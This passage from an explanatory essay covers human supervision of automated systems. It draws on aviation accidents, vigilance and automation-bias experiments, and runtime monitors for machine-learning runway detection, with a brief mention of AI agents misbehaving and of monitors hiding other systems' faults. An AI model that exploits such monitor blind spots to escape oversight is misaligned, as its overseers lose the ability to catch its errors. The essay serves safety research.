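| Turkish 1951 | Silent error | About 100 seconds | Noticing broke, then action |
| Air France 447 | Sudden handover | 46 seconds to the continuous stall warning | Diagnosis broke, then action |
| Lion Air 610 | Repeated error with a hidden cause | Several minutes | Diagnosis broke |
| Ethiopian 302 | The same error, after pilots had learned of MCAS | A few minutes | Action broke |
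| Qantas 72 | Handover, then a sudden error | None before the first dive | Action held without a diagnosis |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Silent error | About a minute | Noticing broke |

The two kinds of failure in the table can overlap. On Qantas 72 the autopilot disconnected, but other computers still had enough control to put the aircraft into a dive. On Air France 447 the flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the pilots' displays, disappeared and then came back. When the continuous stall warning began, the bars were indicating a climb, and the BEA thinks the flying pilot may have followed them. A pilot who takes over after a disconnection may therefore still have to work out which parts of the automation are active and whether to trust them.

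The word "silent" can also mislead. The 737 MAX pilots had many warnings and could feel the nose going down, but they could not see which system was responsible.

### Is "wrong, strong, and silent" a general danger?

Dekker and Woods argue that several of these accidents share a pattern. They build on a 1950 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about literal-minded machines, which cannot check whether their model of the world matches the actual world. Such a machine can work exactly as designed and still do the wrong thing. On Turkish 1951, the automation reduced power, which would have been correct if the aircraft had been about to touch down.

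In their account, automation is "strong" when it can act on its own authority and "silent" when it has low observability, so a supervisor cannot easily see what it is doing, why, or what it will do next. They add a third weakness, poor directability, which makes it hard to change what the system does without taking over completely. MCAS had all three problems. The autothrottle on the Turkish Airlines flight was easy to switch off, but it still reversed the first officer's correct response because nobody had switched it off in time.

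They conclude that mismatches between a machine's model and the world are unavoidable, and that designers should treat this kind of misbehaviour as a top-level failure mode in risk analysis and testing. Woods (2025) has since extended the argument to AI agents, arguing that more capable software does more damage when it misbehaves.

A simpler reading is that these were ordinary design faults with ordinary fixes. After the accidents, Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors, which it could have done from the start, and limited how often and how strongly MCAS could act. An autothrottle that compared both altimeters would probably have rejected the reading of −8 feet. *Machine Failing* (2024) similarly traces military accidents to flaws in how armed forces acquire systems and develop software. If this reading is right, better engineering would prevent many of these cases without any general theory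 of supervision.

The history of the altimeter fault supports part of each view, because the fix was ordinary but late and incomplete. By 2006 new Boeing 737s had software that allowed the touchdown mode only if the two altimeters agreed to within 20 feet. But the Dutch Safety Board found that about 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, could not use it, and no regulator had made it mandatory for the others. Tests after the accident showed that even the new software could not always prevent the error.

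Boeing had also considered the hazard before the crash. In 2004 its safety review board discussed two cases in which a negative height reading had triggered the touchdown mode during an approach. The board decided that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to intervene in time. Boeing thus treated human oversight as a reason to leave a known fault in place, but did not tell pilots how the fault worked. Whichever explanation of the crash is right, someone has to supervise the system until it is fixed.

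The general theory also has weaknesses. Dekker and Woods support it with accidents, which show that the pattern occurs but not how often or whether it is becoming more common. The theory also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Dekker and Woods count the sensor and the pilots' alerts as part of the automation, while an engineer might say that MCAS worked and its sensor failed. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), a commentary in the same journal issue, discusses the limits of the concept of automation failure as those boundaries expand. It suggests that classifying such failures may be more useful for finding hazards during testing than for explaining how to prevent them.

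The Turkish case is also not entirely independent support for the theory, because the later theory and part of the official analysis share an author. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, had already analysed the accident for the Dutch Safety Board as an "automation surprise". The recorded facts do not depend on that interpretation.

The pattern seems real and is a useful prompt for designers, but the evidence leaves open whether ordinary engineering could make it rare. It also fits Air France 447 poorly, because that autopilot disconnected when its data failed. If designers responded to the Turkish Airlines accident by making automation disconnect at the first sign of bad data, they would create more handovers like the one on Air France 447.

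### What accident files leave out

Investigators choose their cases by outcome, so if a hundred crews catch an error and one misses it, they write the long report about the crew that missed it. Accident reports can therefore show how oversight fails, but not how often it fails.

The Dutch Safety Board partly corrected for this in its Turkish Airlines investigation by looking for other flights with the same fault. The aircraft that crashed had given false radio heights on 148 of its last 1,143 flights. Most of these errors had no serious effect, but the autothrottle had wrongly entered its touchdown mode on each of the two days before the crash. The crew disconnected it after four seconds on the approach to London. On the approach to Damascus, the mode stayed active for 94 seconds and the speed fell 16 knots below the selected value before the crew intervened at about 1,400 feet. They then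 switched the autothrottle back on, and the same thing happened again.

The Damascus crew landed safely, so their flight counts as a success, but the error lasted almost as long as it did at Amsterdam. The Damascus crew had more height and caught the error while flying faster. They switched the autothrottle back on, which suggests that they had not understood the fault either.

Four more crews encountered the same fault in the months after the accident, and all took over the throttles within ten seconds. The speed never fell more than four knots below the selected value. In Calgary the first officer was flying manually with one hand on the throttles and felt them move. Pilots get this kind of incidental evidence when they share the work with the automation. However, all four incidents came after Boeing had sent airlines a notice about the crash, so the crews may have been unusually alert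 to the problem.

The BEA examined reports and statements from crews in 17 events under conditions similar to those of Air France 447. Those crews found the situation difficult to analyse, rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed and often thought the stall warning made no sense. Some concentrated first on pitch and engine power. These flights did not crash, so losing the speed readings was survivable. But the good outcomes are weak evidence that the crews had diagnosed the fault, because in some cases the readings may have returned before anyone did anything harmful.

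The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor stopped MCAS by switching off the electric trim, with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, and flew on to Jakarta. The Indonesian investigation found that they did not report everything that had happened, including their use of the trim switches. The Turkish crews who had caught the autothrottle error did not report it either, because the fault did not recur on the return flight or on the ground. When a supervisor corrects a system without reporting the fault, the people who could repair it may never learn of the problem, and the next crew may face it unprepared.

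The best-known figure for normal operations comes from a 2013 report on flight-deck automation by PARC/CAST, a joint working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration and the industry. The report drew on observers who rode in cockpits on ordinary flights, and found that pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about one flight in five. Almost all of those flights ended uneventfully, which is strong evidence that crews are not generally bad at handling faults.

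But most malfunctions are minor, and many come with an alert and a checklist. The figure covers all kinds of equipment, from cabin systems to engines, so it cannot show how often pilots catch automation errors that give no warning. The working group also found that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and are reluctant to intervene. To estimate how often pilots catch silent errors, researchers would also need to count the errors that nobody noticed. The Dutch investigators began to do this when they compared the flight recordings with the pilots' reports.

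## Why do trained people miss errors in systems they are watching?

Observers and experimenters can count some of the errors that crews miss, because they know what went wrong and when. In *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010), Dismukes and Berman examined why two of aviation's main defences against error sometimes fail. They observed 60 ordinary flights by three airlines from two countries, noted every deviation in aircraft control, navigation, communication and planning, and tracked whether anyone in the crew caught and corrected it (Flight Safety Foundation, *Designing a better error trap*, 2010). They found that checklists and monitoring work less well than people generally assume. These were professional crews with an observer in the cockpit, so laziness and poor training are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

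Researchers have proposed four other mechanisms. Attention may decline over a long watch. People may become complacent and check a reliable machine too seldom. They may fall out of the loop, meaning they lose track of what the system is doing. Or they may show automation bias, letting the machine's output, or lack of output, replace other evidence. These mechanisms overlap in practice but should produce different patterns of error. For example, if attention declines, people should do worse late in a watch than early on, whereas automation bias could mislead someone who had just started.

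### Attention over a long watch

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why wartime radar operators missed submarines. In an experiment published in 1948, he had people watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, then got only slightly worse. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an article applying lessons from aviation to AI assistants, gives the usual summary of such research, that even highly motivated people struggle to maintain attention for more than about half an hour. This is a fair summary, although Mackworth's watchers were still catching almost three-quarters of the signals at the end.

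Pilots seldom watch just one dial. Airlines created the job of monitoring pilot after a 1972 crash in which a crew, distracted by a burned-out light bulb, let their aircraft descend into the Florida Everglades. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) tested how well experienced pilots do this job by putting 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a full-motion simulator. Each had to make nine standard callouts as the aircraft descended to assigned altitudes.

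The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 per cent, and only one pilot made all nine. But they did no worse on the third callout of a flight segment than on the first. The segments averaged only 16.5 minutes, so this is a weak test of long watches, although much of the decline in performance in laboratory studies appears within the first 15 minutes.

Other duties impaired monitoring more. Pilots made 42 per cent of callouts when they were talking or operating equipment at the moment one was due, compared with 82 per cent when they were only monitoring. Free time also let their minds wander. When the experimenters asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about, 36 per cent of the answers had nothing to do with the flight.

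Daydreaming was associated with more missed callouts during arrivals but fewer during approaches. During arrivals, when the next altitude was always coming up, pilots whose minds were off the task shortly after a callout was due had made 68 per cent of those callouts, against 91 per cent for pilots whose minds were on it. During approaches, which had gaps between instructions, the daydreamers had made 92 per cent and the others 70 per cent. Casner and Schooler infer that pilots saved their daydreams for moments when nothing was due. Whether daydreaming caused the misses is uncertain, because thoughts reported *before* a callout did not predict whether the pilot made it, though being asked about their thoughts may have reminded pilots to look. Distraction and mind wandering together could account for 23 of the 35 misses, and the other 12 remain unexplained.

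With as much of the flight automated as possible, the same pilots' minds wandered on 21 per cent of probes when they were the pilot flying and on 41 per cent when they were monitoring. When they were monitoring, their minds wandered about equally often whether their colleague was using the automation or flying by hand. Being assigned to watch seems to have mattered more than having a machine to watch, which fits the view, discussed earlier, that people are poor at passive monitoring rather than at monitoring in general.

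### Complacency towards steady automation

Complacency depends on a person's experience of the machine. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

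After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Some people in the constant group had automation that was consistently mediocre, so it did not have to be excellent for people to stop checking it. Constant reliability may have been enough, perhaps because nothing prompted people to revise their first impression of how much checking the automation needed.

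When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Complacency in this experiment therefore seems to be a way of dividing attention among competing tasks rather than a general loss of alertness. However, a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), found that people over-rely on automation even in single tasks, such as looking for cancer on a scan. Reading a scan is harder than checking whether a gauge has moved, so people may save effort within one difficult task much as they do across several easy ones.

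It is also hard to show that anyone in such an experiment checked too little. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency, since even somebody who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere. Roughly, a check is worth making when

*probability of a fault × cost of missing it > cost of looking*

As a machine becomes more reliable, checking it catches fewer errors, so it becomes sensible to look less often. To establish complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often the person *should* have looked and show that they looked less. This objection only partly applies to the result of Parasuraman and colleagues, which compares people doing the same tasks. But the automation those people worked with differed in reliability, and some of the difference between them may be a reasonable response to that.

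### Losing track, and looking without registering

A supervisor can check the displays carefully and still understand the situation poorly. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions. Participants worked at several levels of control, from making every decision themselves, through approving or vetoing the system's choices, to full automation. Then the expert system failed and they had to decide alone.

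People who had lost awareness of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure, and the amount of control they had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Under full automation, they could still report the facts in front of them but were less able to explain what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who choose a route themselves learn why it is better by comparing the options, which they don't need to do when a screen shows them the chosen route.

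The experiment measured delay, which matters a great deal when time is short but perhaps not at all when there is plenty. The two copilots of Air France 447 had a harder problem than people doing a route-planning task, because their aircraft kept moving towards a stall while they tried to understand what was happening.

Eye-tracking research has found a similar gap between seeing and understanding among professionals. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) recorded where 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots looked during a one-hour simulated flight with difficult automation events, and tested what they knew about the automation. The pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the indications of which mode the automation was in. They often failed to confirm that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. In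 other cases they looked at the mode display but did not work out what the new mode would make the aircraft do.

A record of glances can overstate how well someone is monitoring. The pilots of Turkish Airlines 1951 could have looked straight at the word "RETARD" without asking why a touchdown mode was active so high up. Sarter and colleagues attributed the lapses they studied partly to automation that was hard to observe and partly to gaps in what pilots knew about it, and looking more often would not fix either problem.

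People can also miss low-level indications that are in plain view. In 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 slowed to an unsafe speed on its approach to San Francisco. Casner and Schooler point out that none of the four pilots in the cockpit noticed, although the airspeed was on an instrument directly in front of them.

### When the machine's word replaces other evidence

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes two kinds of error that the bias produces. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the automation without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

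An early study by Mosier's group, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, tested commission errors with a simulated engine fire. When an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was *not* on fire, 75 per cent of pilots did so. With a traditional checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake. In later work, the automation falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a real fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). Some later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared, which suggests that pilots' own accounts are an unreliable guide to whether they checked, outside the laboratory as well.

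None of this separates omission errors from ordinary inattention, since people also miss things without automation. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment that separated the two. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to track a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for another six.

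Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not prompt them about, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six events, and students followed it on an average of 3.92 of them. Almost a quarter followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

The students' reliance on the aid is better explained by effort than by too much trust in machines. Reading a prompt is easier than scanning four gauges and a map while tracking a target, and the prompt is usually right. Excessive trust cannot be the main cause here, because when Skitka asked the students how reliable the aid was, they put it at about 81 per cent, below the true figure of 94.

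Jovchevski and colleagues argue for distinguishing weak automation bias, in which the person never consults the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know about it and defer to the machine anyway. They report that belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted errors when the contrary evidence was easy to see, but mattered less when finding it took work. Both explanations could therefore be correct, with saving effort accounting for most weak cases and excessive trust for more of the strong ones.

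For a mistake to count as automation bias, their analysis also requires that contrary evidence was available. The Patriot crew's shooting down of the Tornado, which they cite as an example, is a doubtful case by that test.

Experience does not reliably protect against missed errors. In Mosier's 1998 study, more experienced pilots were, if anything, more likely to make omission errors. When the researchers tested pairs, having a second crew member did not remove automation bias. Making pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect either, though those who said they felt personally accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. That last result is a correlation, and it may arise because conscientious pilots are more likely to report feeling accountable.

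### Automation bias with AI advice

Recent tests have found that doctors are much less accurate when an automated suggestion is wrong. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. The figures for inexperienced radiologists were 80 and 20 per cent. Experience helped, unlike among Mosier's pilots, but the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell by almost half.

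Training in AI did not stop physicians from being misled by errors in its advice in a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues. The researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while the other group scored 85 per cent.

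Neither experiment had a group working without AI, so part of each gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. Skitka's older experiment ruled this out by including an unaided group. The doctors judged each case themselves, with the image or the history in front of them. A person managing by exception may never open a case unless something draws attention to it, so these figures probably do not exaggerate how hard it is to supervise an AI system that acts without prior approval.

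### Bainbridge's ironies as an argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge put several of these problems together in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and flight decks. Her central argument has roughly these steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it cannot cope.
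2. People are bad at watching for events that rarely happen.
3. To take over, a person needs practised skills and an up-to-date picture of the process, and both fade when a machine does the work.
4. Machines tend to need help in unusual conditions, which demand more skill than normal running.
5. So automation leaves people with the work they are least prepared for, and the less often a machine needs them, the less prepared they will be.

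The experiments support an amended version of the second premise. Mackworth found the decline in performance over time that Bainbridge had in mind. Casner and Schooler's pilots showed no such decline but still missed a quarter of their callouts, so varying a monitor's duties may replace one cause of missed events with another.

The third premise is that supervisors lose both their awareness of the situation and their skill. Endsley and Kiris's results support the claim about awareness, at least under full automation. The evidence on skill is more mixed. The 16 pilots in Casner and Schooler's study also flew by hand for a companion paper by Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014). Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising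 that an instrument had failed. If that pattern is general, a supervisor's ability to notice and diagnose a fault will fade before the ability to act on it.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that AI can have a similar effect on skilled perception. They examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. When working without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

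Laboratory experiments do not test the first premise, which concerns designers, or the fourth, which concerns operating conditions. The 737 MAX crashes at least illustrate the first, and the crash of Air France 447 at least illustrates the fourth.

Bainbridge's conclusion is about how well prepared people are for the work automation leaves them. They may still be safer with the automation, because a machine that seldom fails can prevent more errors than its supervisors miss. In Skitka's study, for example, students with the aid made about 83 correct responses on the 88 events it handled correctly, while students without it made about 72. Subtracting these scores from the overall totals shows that, on the 12 events where the aid was silent or wrong, students with it got about 5.6 right and students without it about 11.8. Overall, students with the aid made about five more correct responses,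 because they got about 11 more right on the first set of events and about six fewer on the second.

Those averages also give a rough break-even point. The aid added about 0.127 correct responses for each event it handled properly and cost about 0.516 for each one it did not. If *f* is the share of events that it gets wrong or misses, the benefit disappears when

0.127 × (1 − *f*) = 0.516 × *f*, or *f* ≈ 0.20

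The aid in the experiment failed on 12 per cent of events, so it was worth having. That conclusion assumes that people would rely just as much on a worse aid and that all events matter equally. In a cockpit, though, one missed stall is worse than many late radio calls.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Bainbridge's last step implies that the more a machine does, the better performance is while the machine works and the worse it is when the machine fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) looked for it in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance clearly improved and workload tended to fall, but people's awareness of the situation and performance after an automation failure got worse.

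The drawbacks were most likely to appear when automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing the action for them. Management by exception goes well past that point. An aid that only helped with analysis, for example by displaying the speed trend more clearly, might bring some of the benefit with fewer of the drawbacks.

Jamieson and Skraaning then looked for the trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. They did not find it, and in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) they questioned whether the laboratory result extends to such workplaces. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study was "no proper test" of the lumberjack effect.

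That reply has some merit. To test the effect, an experimenter has to let operators come to depend on the automation, make it fail unexpectedly, and then compare how well they cope at different degrees of automation. Licensed operators are also scarce and expensive to recruit, so studies of them tend to be small and can easily miss a real difference. If the reply is right, the trade-off exists in nuclear plants too, but the experiment could not detect it.

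But the effect could depend on the workplace. In most laboratory studies, the automation fails a set number of times, at random moments, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when. Operators of real equipment learn that it performs poorly in certain conditions and can watch it more closely then. A control room also has procedures, colleagues and many instruments that do not depend on the automation, and a plant often changes slowly enough for the crew to use them. If these things help operators catch errors, the size of the trade-off would vary with how much independent evidence people have and how predictable the machine's failures are.

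Expertise alone is a less convincing explanation. Mosier's professional pilots shut down a healthy engine because of one false message, and Dratsch's senior radiologists followed wrong suggestions about images they were trained to read. Besides their training, the nuclear operators may have had long experience of where their particular automation goes wrong. Supervisors of a new AI system start without that experience, and an update that changes how the system fails can make some of what they have learned obsolete.

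## How can a supervisor learn that the system is wrong or outside its competence?

Supervisors who do not yet know where a system tends to fail need warnings, and the system itself is often a poor source of them. If its information about its situation is false, its actions will fit that information, and everything will look normal in its own data. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, the autothrottle received a false height and cut the power, which was appropriate for that height, so it had no fault to report.

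A warning therefore has to draw on something other than the data that caused the system's error. A second altimeter that reads 2,000 feet is evidence that the first reading is wrong, and it gives the crew a height to use instead. Fog is weaker evidence against a camera system that engineers tested only in clear weather. It suggests that the system is unreliable, but the system may still be right, and the fog gives the crew no other way to locate the runway.

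Automatic monitors can supply both kinds of evidence, but someone has to watch them too. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. They found that one automated system can hide another's misbehaviour, and that obscure links between systems can make separate backups fail together. When a monitor missed a fault it was meant to detect, the lack of an alert could delay or mislead the crew's diagnosis.

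### Independent sensors and cross-checks

The most direct check compares two measurements of the same quantity and raises an alert when they differ by more than a set tolerance. With two sensors, the supervisor can tell that something is wrong but not which reading to trust. With a third, the system can reject a reading that disagrees with the other two.

Comparing sensors fails when they share a weakness. Ice can block several airspeed probes at once, and their wrong readings may agree. Comparison also fails when the second source cannot provide evidence in time. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported, with its highest level of certainty, that the United States had launched five missiles. Ground radar showed nothing, but it would not have picked up real missiles in the first few minutes either. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false, partly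 because a real first strike would hardly consist of five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the system.

Petrov compared the report with background knowledge that the faulty sensor could not affect. Software can do something similar with geometry. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, built such a check for a system that works out an aircraft's position from a camera image of the runway. It runs as follows:

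1. A neural network locates the four corners of the runway in the image and estimates how uncertain each location is.
2. A program finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners, given the runway's true dimensions.
3. It calculates where the corners should appear in an image taken from that position.
4. It measures the gaps between the calculated and detected corners. A gap counts for more if the network was confident about that corner.
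5. If the total is too large, it rejects the whole set of measurements.

The method comes from satellite navigation, where receivers use it to detect a faulty satellite signal. Four corners give eight image coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so two degrees of freedom are left over for checking. Leaving out a correction for the geometry, the total is

*S* = Σ (gap / predicted standard deviation)²

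If the network's uncertainty estimates are accurate, *S* follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. A designer who accepts a false alarm on 1 per cent of good images would set the limit at about 9.2.

In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position could fit both the correct near corners and the misplaced far ones, so the check rejected the result. When Valentin and colleagues introduced the same error into their other validation images, the check's scores were clearly different from normal ones. Because the error was large and of a kind the check is well suited to catch, the test provides little evidence that the check would catch smaller ones.

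The check misses errors that are consistent with each other. If all four corners shift together, they can fit a wrong aircraft position perfectly. If the network detected a parallel runway of the same size, its output should also pass, because the corners would still have the expected geometry. To catch that mistake, the crew or the software would need a separate source of position, such as satellite navigation.

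### Monitoring the approved domain

Some warnings concern the system's operating conditions rather than its output. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed to work in. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, designers are expected to include a monitor that checks whether inputs stay inside this domain. The designer defines the domain as a set of limits, and the monitor raises an alert if any current measurement falls outside them.

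*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) defines an operating domain for software that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. The domain includes a cone of normal approaches, which requires the aircraft to be within three nautical miles of the runway, on a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, and banked by no more than 10 degrees, with similar limits on its other angles. In service, the monitor would get these values from satellite and inertial sensors, so a misleading image could not corrupt them. These simple rules are also easier to verify and certify than a neural network.

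The monitor can only check conditions for which it has data. The domain also required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the images came without weather data, so the monitor checked only the approach geometry and would have passed an aircraft on a perfect approach in fog.

A domain monitor also depends on the designers having drawn the boundary in the right place. When Dario and colleagues compared a public set of 12,212 training images with their domain, only about 64 per cent fell inside it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls defining the domain a key remaining challenge, and notes that regulators have issued no guidelines on tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. Even with a good boundary, the monitor misses every error the system makes in approved conditions.

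### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Machine-learning systems tend to do worse on inputs unlike their training data, even under officially approved conditions. Detectors identify such inputs by comparing them with the training data. Dario and colleagues measured the brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges in every training image, then calculated the normal range of each property, leaving out roughly the most extreme 1 per cent of values. Their detector flags any new image that falls outside any of these ranges.

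This can be done before the runway software runs and without knowing the right answer. But an image with ordinary brightness and detail can still show something new, such as a runway with unfamiliar markings. To catch that, a detector has to interpret the image's content, which is much harder.

Dario and colleagues tested their detector by degrading images in five ways. In the heaviest fog, it rejected about 95 per cent of images, including 96 per cent of those the runway software got wrong. But the software was right on 71 per cent of the foggy images, so most rejections were unnecessary. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the software was wrong on 39 per cent of images, and the detector caught only about one in six of those errors.

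Another type of monitor checks the neural network's internal values while the network runs. Dario and colleagues recorded these values whenever the network correctly found a runway in training, grouped them, and marked the range each group covered. In use, the monitor flags any detection whose values fall outside all these ranges. This comes closer to checking for actual errors, but the monitor depends on the network it is checking. Under the heaviest image noise, the software was wrong on 82 per cent of images, and this monitor caught only about 6 per cent of the errors. The simpler image detector rejected all of those images.

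### How much the monitors caught

The same experiment compared the three monitors on 2,212 undegraded images of runways that the software had not seen before. The software was wrong on 20.2 per cent of them. The percentages below follow from the published results:

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of all images rejected | Share of rejections that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved domain | 23% | 21% | 22% |
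| Unfamiliar input | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Network's internal values | 20% | 11% | 38% |
| All three together | 48% | 41% | 24% |

Catching almost half the errors has to be compared with chance. A monitor that rejected 41 per cent of images at random would catch about 41 per cent of the errors, and about 20 per cent of its rejections would be actual errors. The domain and unfamiliar-input monitors were barely better than this, while the monitor of internal values was clearly better. The software was still wrong on about 18 per cent of the images that all three monitors accepted.

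The comparison is slightly unfair to the first two monitors, which are meant to detect risky conditions rather than individual errors. Dario and colleagues also counted an image as wrong unless the detected box closely matched the runway, and they chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, so better results should be possible. They still conclude that the monitors leave the system available too little of the time for safety-critical use. If a supervisor received these rejections as alerts, about three in four would be false.

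### Confidence estimates

Many systems attach a confidence score to each output, and EASA's guidance expects designers to provide some indication of confidence. However, the raw score is a poor guide to uncertainty. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* that runway detectors' scores often overstate or understate the true uncertainty and come with no statistical guarantee.

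A confidence estimate is calibrated if events given a 90 per cent probability happen about 90 per cent of the time. A supervisor also needs estimates that distinguish easy cases from hard ones, which calibration does not guarantee. Valentin and colleagues point out that a forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day can be calibrated if that figure matches the yearly average, but the forecast does not help anyone plan a particular day.

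Valentin and colleagues trained their network to output an uncertainty for each runway corner, penalising confident errors. The uncertainty estimates were close to calibrated on familiar kinds of image, though slightly overconfident. The researchers suggest widening them by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. They also warn that the network may make severe errors with high confidence on unfamiliar images, which is why they added the geometric check.

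Conformal prediction offers a firmer guarantee by using the system's past errors. The designer collects *N* cases with known answers, which the system did not train on, and sorts its errors from smallest to largest. To allow a miss rate of at most ε, the designer takes the error in position

*k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

With 99 past cases and a permitted miss rate of 5 per cent, *k* is 95, so the next error will be no larger than the 95th smallest past error at least 95 per cent of the time. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies this method to deciding when to alert, so the user can choose the miss rate.

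Zouzou and colleagues used it to enlarge the box that a detector draws around the runway. Later stages of the landing system need the whole runway inside the box, and very few of the original boxes fully contained it, although they overlapped it well. With a target of 70 per cent, the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74 to 77 per cent of cases and were on average 7 to 12 pixels larger on each side. A landing system would need a much higher percentage, which would require larger and less precise boxes.

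The guarantee is an average, so the system could meet its overall target while missing far more often in a rare and difficult condition. It also assumes that new cases come from the same pool as the old ones. That assumption fails when the system is outside its competence, which is when the supervisor most needs the estimate. Confidence estimates are therefore best at showing that a familiar kind of case, such as a small and distant runway, is hard.

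### Requests for help

A system that can tell it is approaching a limit could ask the supervisor for help before reaching it. Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Penn State University, argued at a 2026 conference that most autonomous systems cannot recognise their own limits and call for help (Aerospace America, 2026). Without such calls, the supervisor has to watch continuously and hope to intervene fast enough.

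To request help, the system needs to measure its remaining margin, estimate when it will run out, and alert the supervisor while enough is left to intervene. For example, the autopilot on the China Airlines 747 could have warned the crew that it was running out of control force long before they disconnected it. Woods lists the same idea among promising developments, under the name "capacity for maneuver". Each agent tracks how much room it has left to respond, and adapts before that room is gone.

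The content of the request also matters. Pritchett wants automation to announce what it is doing and why, and to explain its strategy in terms that a busy pilot can quickly grasp. Her model is a pilot who tells a colleague in advance that they will slow down if they meet turbulence. EASA's guidance similarly calls for systems to warn users of unsafe operating conditions early enough for them to correct the conditions, and for users to be trained to handle the monitors' outputs. By this standard, the autopilot on Air France 447 did not request help, because it handed over control at the same moment as it announced the problem.

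Requests for help from the system work well when a problem develops gradually toward a limit that the system can measure. The system will not send a request when an error leaves every measured margin looking normal, as on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, or when the limit is one its designers did not know about. A supervisor who comes to expect requests may also take their absence as a sign that all is well, which is a form of automation bias.

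### Where to set the alert threshold

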